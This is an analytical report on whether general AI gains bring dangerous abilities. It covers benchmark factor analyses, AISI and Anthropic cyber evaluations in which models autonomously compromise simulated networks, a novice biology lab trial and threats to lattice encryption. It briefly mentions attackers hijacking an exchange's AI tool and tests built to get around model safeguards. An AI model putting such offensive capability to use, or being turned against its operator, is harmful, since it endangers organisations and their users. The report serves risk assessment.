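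Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the model's score on a coding test from 29.7% to 40.6%. Its average on four tests that need little reasoning, including reading comprehension and following instructions, rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. Imitation lowered that average to 21.1% in one version and 29.0% in another. So mathematics training can improve performance on other tasks if the model learns from its own attempts. But all these tests have fixed scoring rules, so they are only a partial guide to work that is hard to check.

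Yin and colleagues tested open-ended conversation directly. They trained a small model on 5,000 prompts and varied both the prompts and the source of the score.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | School and contest maths (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Maths prompts, automatic check of answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
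| Chat prompts, score from a model of human preferences | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on checkable mathematics improved conversation a lot, but only about half as much as training on conversation itself. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts from many subjects, did not close the gap, scoring 30.3% on the conversation test.

The chat-trained model's results are hard to explain under the leading account, because it improved almost as much at mathematics without ever seeing a correct answer. The model trained with automatic checking had a clearer advantage on the hardest contest problems, scoring 14.3% against 11.7%. The experiment used a small model and problems far easier than open research, and an AI judged the conversations. Still, training on checkable answers is evidently not the only way to improve reasoning.

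Training on office work can also improve coding. Researchers at Surge AI trained an open model on 363 long office tasks that included no software engineering. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta et al., 2026) reports a gain of 5.8 percentage points on a test of software repairs and attributes it to general working habits, such as keeping the original goal in view and verifying the result. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie et al., 2026) reports the same gain, apparently from the same experiment, and gains of varying size on four other tests. Surge AI benefits if its tasks have such broad effects, so independent replication would be valuable.

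Training in one environment can also make agents worse in another. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) finds modest gains in most cases when agents are tested in unfamiliar environments. But after training on BabyAI, a simple instruction-following game, one group of models' score on a simulated shopping task fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

Letting a model reason for longer before it answers also helps less when quality is hard to measure. *R2-Write* (2026) finds that longer reasoning improved scores noticeably less on creative-writing tests than on mathematics. These studies suggest that training on tasks with checkable answers builds some general skills, but that doing open-ended work well also requires training on that kind of work.

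### Where dangerous abilities fall on this scale

Exploiting software resembles mathematics in how easily attempts can be checked and repeated. A computer can check within seconds whether an attack on a test machine has worked, and a developer can then restore the machine and try again on thousands of copies at once. Karpathy includes finding and exploiting vulnerabilities among the skills in which AI has made striking progress (The Decoder, *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*).

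Repeated attempts also help attackers. An attacker who has a copy of the target's software can fail 299 times in private and needs only one working exploit, so pass@k is the relevant measure. Retrying is harder on a live network, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders and the attacker cannot reset the network afterwards. Errors also accumulate in an attack with many steps, although the attacker can often see whether each step has worked.

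AI research falls between mathematics and office work. A program can measure whether a change makes a model train faster or score higher, but large training runs are expensive, and nobody can automatically score the choice of a research direction.

Feedback in laboratory biology is much slower and harder to interpret. Experiments can take days or weeks and use up materials, and when one fails, researchers may not know whether the idea was wrong or a sample was contaminated. Making 300 attempts in a row takes five hours at one minute each, but almost six years at one week each. Laboratories can run experiments in parallel, but only as far as their equipment and staff allow. Developers can train models on biology questions with known answers, so a model's knowledge may improve much faster than its ability to get an experiment to work. Reliable simulations or automated laboratories would narrow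 that gap by making feedback faster and cheaper.

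## Do general gains bring dangerous abilities with them?

General gains have made AI models better at hacking, most clearly at finding flaws in software. Training choices seem to matter more for whether a model can turn those flaws into working attacks. In biology, models do very well on written tests, but a laboratory trial with models from mid-2025 found little sign that they helped novices do the practical work.

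Most of the evidence on whether general gains bring dangerous abilities comes from statistical comparisons of many models' scores on many tests. Cases where we know whether a developer trained a model for a dangerous skill are much rarer, but they are better evidence of cause.

### How to find a common factor

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. Here is an invented one:

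| Model | Maths | Bookkeeping | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 11 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 11 |
| D | 80 | 40 | 32 |

The correlation between two tests is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely their scores rise and fall together. In this table, every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.80.

Principal component analysis then looks for the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It first puts the tests on the same scale, so that each has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1 and the three together have a variance of 3. If every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, the best sum weights the tests equally. Its share of the total variance is

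(1 + 2*r*) / 3 = (1 + 1.6) / 3 ≈ 87%

With unrelated tests, *r* would be zero and the share would be only 33%.

A single component therefore explains 87% of the variation in the invented table. But the hacking score hardly changes from model A to model C, while the maths score triples. The hacking score then nearly triples from model C to model D. A dangerous ability can therefore stay flat for several generations and then jump, even when there is a strong common factor.

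### What the studies find

The 79.4% figure in *One Capability or Many* comes from 12 tests and 96 configurations, each a model at a particular setting, such as high reasoning effort. The average correlation between two tests was 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75% for 156 models and ten tests. Both studies took their scores from Artificial Analysis, so they are not fully independent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports 90%, but for only 19 models and five tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

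The share of variation that the first component explains depends heavily on which tests researchers include. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that it is only about half in a more diverse collection, which includes video questions and a factory-building game. Epoch AI had to estimate that collection's missing scores, which adds uncertainty. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median correlation is 0.79 between tests of the same type and 0.68 between tests of different types, such as mathematics and coding.

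Researchers also disagree about how many smaller factors there are. *One Capability or Many* keeps one factor, while *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) identifies eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 tests. Part of the disagreement comes from how each paper decides when a factor is too small to count. *One Capability or Many* keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data of the same size would be expected to produce, which is a strict rule with only 96 rows.

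The variation that the main factor doesn't explain can still be important. *One Capability or Many* used 12 tests, including four of professional or agent work, and predicted each of those four from the other 11. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This modest improvement reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well. Performance on professional tasks therefore mostly follows general performance, but about a fifth of the variation remains unexplained.

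### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Different models take different tests, so a simple average would favour models that had taken the easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoids this by estimating the difficulty of each test together with the capability of each model. It combines 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The expected score of model *m* on test *b* is

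score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*b*) × (*C*(*m*) − *D*(*b*))))

Here *C*(*m*) is the model's capability and *D*(*b*) is the test's difficulty. A model should score 50% when the two are equal. The slope *α*(*b*) determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

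Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty (145.4). If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. The same general gain can look like steady progress on one test and a leap on another. If tests of a dangerous ability have steep slopes, a modest general gain could produce a large increase in danger.

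The index also correlates with METR's time horizons, which come mainly from software tasks and are the closest of these measures to AI research. It explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual tests.

The general index contains almost no hacking tests, so a high ECI is only indirect evidence that a model can hack. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate Cyber ECI that adds 34 computer security tests. Epoch AI scales it to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so comparing the two cannot show whether hacking is improving faster than everything else. But the Cyber ECI can show when one model jumps ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which used an earlier set of about fifteen tests, found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90% confidence interval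 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI and METR figures showing that hacking and software skills grew at similar rates before those two models, with time horizons doubling every four to five months.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) finds that, among 32 models, those that more often generated valid biological sequences also more often generated hazardous ones, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Some of that correlation may be automatic, since a sequence presumably has to be valid before it can do harm. Both skills are also biological, so the result doesn't show whether a model that improves at mathematics or bookkeeping will get better at designing sequences.

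### Why scores can rise together without a common cause

Suppose developers steadily improve two unrelated abilities. A model's score on a test of each one depends on its release date, plus random variation with a standard deviation equal to five months of progress. The random variation on one test is unrelated to that on the other. If models come out evenly over three years, the variance of their release dates is 36² / 12 = 108, measured in months squared. The correlation between the tests is then

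108 / (108 + 25) ≈ 0.81

This correlation is as high as the average in *One Capability or Many*, although the two abilities are related only through the models' release dates. For models released within a single six-month period, the variance of the dates is only 3, so the correlation falls to 3 / 28, or about 0.11.

Real data have the same problem. Epoch AI notes that METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and that models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

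One way to correct for this is to remove the part of each score that release date predicts, then repeat the analysis on the remainder. When *One Capability or Many* did this, the main factor went from explaining 74.5% of the variation the tests share to explaining 59.6%. The size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) instead removed the effect of model size, which reduced the average correlation in an older collection of models from 0.64 to 0.48. The tests still have something in common after each correction, so release date and model size are not the whole explanation.

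But neither correction removes the effect of developers' choices. A company with more money, more computing power and better staff may work on mathematics, coding and security separately, and its models would then lead in all three at any given date. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the 96 configurations represent only 89 distinct models, and successive models from one company share much of their data and methods.

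Epoch AI describes the two possibilities as a "deep" and a "contingent" world. In the deep world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, developers have to work on each skill separately, and they do so because customers want models with many skills. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI considers the distinctive capability profile of the 2024 and 2025 Claude models weak evidence for the contingent world, because it matches Anthropic's focus on coding at the time.

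The difference matters for safety. In a contingent world, a developer could make a model much better at mathematics or accounting and leave out the training that would make it good at hacking, but in a deep world the model would become good at hacking even without that training.

### Where Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from

Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview suggests that general gains do bring dangerous abilities with them, at least for skills close to coding. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026) that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities. They attributed these abilities to general improvements that also made it better at repairing software.

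The change was abrupt. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. They also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash that each could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never higher. Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs, the fifth level.

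A general gain can produce a jump of this size without any new skill. If an exploit takes ten steps, raising a model's reliability on each step from 60% to 95% increases its overall success rate from 0.6% (0.6^10) to about 60% (0.95^10). Mythos Preview's lead on the Cyber ECI fits this explanation, but a jump caused by special training would look the same.

Some people outside the company suspect special training. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, Beren (2026) argues that Mythos Preview was probably the first model whose developer had seriously used reinforcement learning for hacking. Beren offers this only as a suspicion, so it is weaker evidence than the company's direct statement. But outsiders cannot check that statement, and the word "explicitly" does not rule out indirect training. For example, training a model to find and fix bugs would teach it much of what a hacker needs, even if nobody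 gave it a hacking task.

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released about a week after announcing Mythos Preview, provides something closer to an experiment. During training, the company tried ways to "differentially reduce" the model's hacking skill, according to the announcement reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*. The model was better than Opus 4.6 in general but only about as good at hacking, as Mowshowitz notes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. A developer can apparently improve a model in general without making it much better at hacking, at least when the general improvement is small and the developer is trying to separate the two.

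Claude Opus 5, released in July, is a more informative case. Anthropic did not specifically train it for cyber tasks and thinks its hacking skill probably reflects general gains. Quartz (2026) reports that the skill nevertheless improved, and gives these results from Anthropic's tests on open-source software:

| Model | Flaws found | Working exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80% | 13 |

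Opus 5 was therefore as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but much worse at exploiting them. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the two models were comparable on many other tests, and Anthropic judged their AI research abilities comparable too. If all dangerous abilities followed general ability, Opus 5 should have been about as good as Mythos 5 at writing exploits.

SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents the gap as a deliberate result of avoiding training on offensive tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the company's April statement, because if Mythos Preview learned to write exploits without such training, the lack of it alone cannot explain why Opus 5 is weak. The Mythos models may have another advantage, such as size, or Anthropic may have given Mythos 5 cyber training that Mythos Preview did not have. Some of the Mythos models' ordinary training may also have happened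 to teach exploitation. A clean test would compare two models of the same size whose training differed only in the hacking tasks.

The results still support a distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them. General gains brought the ability to find flaws, even though the developer avoided training for it, but did not bring the ability to exploit them to the same extent. This fits Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview, which found a clear leap in writing exploits but noted that earlier models had already been very good at finding flaws. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked software project, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

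Leaving out cyber training therefore reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Unless safeguards prevented it, a skilled attacker could use a model like Opus 5 to find flaws, then write the exploits without its help. An unskilled attacker would get much less from it. By contrast, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning.

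### Models that rank differently by field

The best model overall on SemiAnalysis's GDPx is not the best in every field, as it would be if a single ability determined performance everywhere. The test's fields include cybersecurity, biology and AI research (which SemiAnalysis labels "recursive self-improvement"). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra led by late November with 19.3%, while the best score at the start of the month was 12%. Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 16.4%. But Astra was poor at software engineering, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, sixth overall with 10.1%, was the best at biology.

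The biology result is probably a poor measure of ability. Kan and colleagues suspect that Neon came first because the OpenAI and Anthropic models refused more of the tasks. Many models also have safety classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. These affect scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Claude Fable 5 is an extreme case because it hands hacking requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that it therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. Public scores in dangerous fields measure what a company allows its model to do for users, which may be much less than the model can do.

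Astra's weakness in software engineering is better evidence against a single ability, because classifiers rarely interfere there. But the 206 tasks are split among 11 fields, an average of about 19 each, so one extra success raises a model's score in a typical field by about 5 percentage points. At these low success rates, one or two tasks can easily change the order of the models.

GDPx also offers some support for a common factor. Kan and colleagues find that Google's models trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic in virtually all fields. So a large overall lead usually extends to most kinds of work, though models with similar overall scores may have quite different strengths. This is roughly what one would expect from a dominant factor that leaves a fifth or more of the variation unexplained.

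### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Biology provides the strongest evidence that a model can score highly on tests without giving people a dangerous ability. By 2025, frontier models outperformed experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge helped beginners do laboratory work.

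They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet without AI. The other could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones.

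The five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

AI did seem to help with some of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The pooled estimate across tasks is that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Plausible values range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit.

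The participants' records suggest why the benefit was limited. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone handle the equipment may have taught them things a written answer could not.

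The trial cannot rule out a substantial effect on the full process, even for the models it tested. If ten people in the AI group had completed the core tasks, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would still not have been statistically significant. The trial also covered only novices working alone. A trained biologist already has the practical skills these participants lacked, and might gain more from a model's knowledge or need it less.

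The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. They are more than a year newer and much better at long tasks, and they may make fewer of the sequence errors that held participants back. But better advice would not necessarily improve a beginner's manual skills, so the benefit may not have grown in line with test scores. Anthropic cautiously treats Opus 5 as capable of helping with known chemical or biological weapons, though not with new kinds.

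The trial also compared people with AI to people without it, rather than people using weaker and stronger models, so it does not measure how much a general gain adds. A new trial could measure this by giving some novices models from mid-2025 and others models from late 2026, with the same laboratory and tasks.

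## How fast is AI's ability to attack computer systems growing?

By February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that AI models could complete was doubling about every five months, and some later models have exceeded that pace. On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of a well-protected simulated company network in every run they finished. No security team was watching it, so the result is weaker evidence about organisations that monitor their networks closely.

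### Timing models against human experts

AISI tests models on separate tasks and on simulated networks. In each separate task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that human experts completed more than a third of these tasks while being timed. For the rest, AISI uses experts' estimates of how long they would take.

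AISI uses the models' success rates to estimate their time horizons. METR, which does the same for software, fits a logistic curve to each model's results. In its simplest form, the model's chance of completing a task that takes an expert *t* hours is

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. AISI's main trend uses the 80% horizon, which is a quarter of *h* if *β* is 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon was 16 minutes.

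AISI keeps the limit on each model low, at 2.5 million tokens per task, so that it can compare models over time. Without this limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what an attacker who can pay for more tokens could do with the same model.

### From eight months to less than five

In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated that they had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Horizons grow by a factor of about 2.8 a year at the slower pace and 5.9 at the faster one. Over two years, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about two hours at the slower pace and about nine hours at the faster one.

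Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell exactly how far above, because its tests had too few hard tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and did the same with the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. AISI did not know whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

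The choice of starting date also has a large effect on these estimates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which worked with ten professional security experts. METR (2026) gives software estimates for several periods:

| Skill and source | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
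| Hacking, AISI | since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Hacking, Lyptus Research | since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Hacking, Lyptus Research | since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Software, METR | since 2019 | 6.5 months | 3.6 times |
| Software, METR | since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |
| Software, METR | since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17 times |

Both skills have grown faster in recent years. If AISI's November estimate used older models than its February estimate, part of the apparent acceleration between the two comes from the February estimate's later starting date. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

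### Is the software trend independent evidence?

AISI also fitted a trend to METR's software results since late 2024, measured at 80% reliability, and got a doubling time of 4.2 months. The two groups tested different skills on different tasks, so the agreement makes it less likely that AISI's estimate is a quirk of its own tests.

But the two trends are not independent. They track models from many of the same companies and measure closely related skills. Both groups also have few human timings for long tasks, which weakens both trends. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

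That the two skills are growing at similar rates is also unsurprising, because other technical skills have improved at comparable rates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons for science questions, contest mathematics and software were all between 50 and 200 minutes and doubling every 2 to 6 months.

The software and cyber trends may have diverged with Mythos Preview. The model was far above AISI's cyber trend, but including it shortens the software doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4. This suggests that it improved more at hacking than at software. The evidence is weak, because a single model has a limited effect on a fitted trend and METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

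### The simulated networks

Real attacks can require dozens of connected steps, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a small company network without active defenders. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on systems that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part that simulates ordinary office computers, so the failure is only weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

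AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, since there were so few attempts. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded the gains were not limited to one family of models.

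AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for corporate systems, network management and research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no deliberate weak path for models to find. The model starts with network access but no login details, and has to gain administrative control of the research area.

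AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical time and cost:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
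| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit in AISI's separate tasks. Both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

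The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but it may not always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. Even so, the model was far more reliable than the best agents were at accounting in July, when none got more than 2.6% of tasks completely right in all eight attempts.

Going from no successes to all successes on Zero Energy also makes the gain look bigger than it was. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that require finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra raised the success rate from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. Sol therefore already had considerable hacking skill, even though it failed every time on Zero Energy. Sol did slightly better on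 the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are only rough.

### What the tests leave out

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary user could get them to do. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These protections help only while the developer controls access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring. AISI has found that such models are four to six months behind the frontier, and Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open models to match Astra's cyber ability during 2027.

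Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems were responding to alerts. A good security team would have a lot of time to notice an intruder who is active for 15 hours, but a company that checks its alerts only on weekday mornings might miss the whole attack.

A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. According to AISI's researchers, whom Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, this meant the models started as if somebody had already compromised the network. The runs are therefore poor evidence of how well the models can break in from outside. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users. An important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.

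In other ways, the results may understate the danger. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the models' results. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on a different model's earlier progress against the same target. Tests of one model at a time would miss this. RAND also thinks models may soon master all the tests that consist of separate tasks, and wants new tests with active defenders.

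According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh says the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own.

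### Attacks outside the laboratory

Recent incidents show that AI is playing some part in real attacks, but not how fast attackers' abilities are growing. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions "AI-enabled". Some of the department's services were still offline a week later. The phrase could describe an agent that carried out most of the attack or a chatbot that helped write a convincing email.

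AI's role in the Binance theft is less clear. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026). According to a Futurism report from the same month, Binance's own investigation found months of preparation, including fake job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

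The reason to call this an AI attack is that the attackers hijacked an AI tool belonging to Binance. The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft shows that a company's own AI can create a weakness. AISI's time horizons do not measure this problem, which is separate from a model's skill at hacking.

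AI can also make attacks more damaging even if no model can complete one alone. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' basic goals but highly likely to help attackers work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. To estimate a growth rate from incidents, researchers would need comparable records of failed and successful attacks, including how much each one relied on AI.

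### Would general measures have predicted the jumps?

General measures correctly suggested that AI's hacking ability would improve quickly, but they could not have been used to predict when a model would break into a particular network. METR's range of doubling times for technical skills, 2 to 6 months, implies growth of 4 to 64 times in a year. One of the main researchers behind METR's original time-horizon study warned in January 2026 that many people overstate the precision of such measurements.

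Forecasts of general progress were also too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast made in early 2026, when the longest measured time horizon on software tasks was about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and the forecaster raised this to 24 to allow for faster recent growth. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. At the pace METR has measured since 2023, that would double to 24 hours by June.

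AISI's forecasts were also too low, although it had much more information about hacking. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI kept raising its forecasts during the year, but AI's cyber abilities still grew faster than it predicted.

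Such predictions fail partly because a time horizon is an average over many tasks, while a range is a single task. In the formula above with *β* equal to 1, a model's horizon must become 81 times longer to raise its chance of success at a given task length from 10% to 90%. At one doubling every 4.7 months, that would take about two and a half years. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, and both models came out in 2026. Success on a particular network may depend on a few difficult steps, and once a model can do them, it can go from almost certain failure to almost certain success.

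Mathematical results would not have identified the dangerous model either. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy network. Three weeks after that proof, in August, an internal version of Astra solved ten open problems, which looks like a warning only in hindsight. The comparison is imperfect because Ultra may be stronger than the version AISI tested. AISI could settle this by running Ultra on Zero Energy.

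## Does better mathematics threaten encryption?

Better mathematics threatens encryption, because most encryption is secure only as long as certain mathematical problems remain hard. In 2026 AI models found weaknesses in several encryption schemes, including some that protect the internet today. No one has publicly reported a practical break of a system in use.

Breaking encryption is the dangerous ability that follows most directly from mathematical skill. A fast enough solution to the mathematical problem behind an encryption scheme is itself an attack on the scheme, whereas a model that is good at proofs may still be bad at breaking into networks. A mathematical weakness is also harder to repair than a software bug, which a programmer can fix with an update. The weakness affects every correct implementation of an algorithm, and replacing the algorithm everywhere can take years.

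### Hard problems and lattices

Public-key encryption lets people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret. A bank can publish one key that anyone can use to lock a message, and keep a private key that unlocks it. In principle, an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one, but only by solving a problem that would take far too long. For RSA, a widely used system, the problem is to find the two large prime numbers whose product forms part of the public key. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a software update, depend on similar problems.

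Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Cryptographers trust them because decades of attempts to solve them quickly have failed. A large quantum computer could solve RSA's problem quickly, but no existing machine is big enough. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore started a competition for replacements in 2016, as Cloudflare's *NIST’s first post-quantum standards* (2024) describes. In August 2024, NIST published three "post-quantum" standards. Two of them, ML-KEM for setting up shared keys and ML-DSA for signing messages, depend on lattices.

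A lattice is an infinite grid of regularly spaced points. Quanta Magazine's *Celebrated Cryptography Algorithm Gets an Upgrade* (2023) gives the example of the points one can reach by adding and subtracting copies of [3, 2] and [1, 4]. Subtracting the second from the first gives [2, −2], the shortest step between points in this lattice. Finding the shortest step is easy in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions it can take impossibly long if the lattice is described using long steps.

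ML-KEM and ML-DSA use a related problem called learning with errors. The attacker sees a table of numbers *A* and a list *b*, where

*b* = *A* × *s* + *e* (mod *q*)

Here *s* is the secret, *e* is a list of small random errors, and "mod *q*" means that the numbers wrap around at *q*. School algebra would reveal the secret if there were no errors, but combining the equations in the usual way makes the errors grow until they hide the answer.

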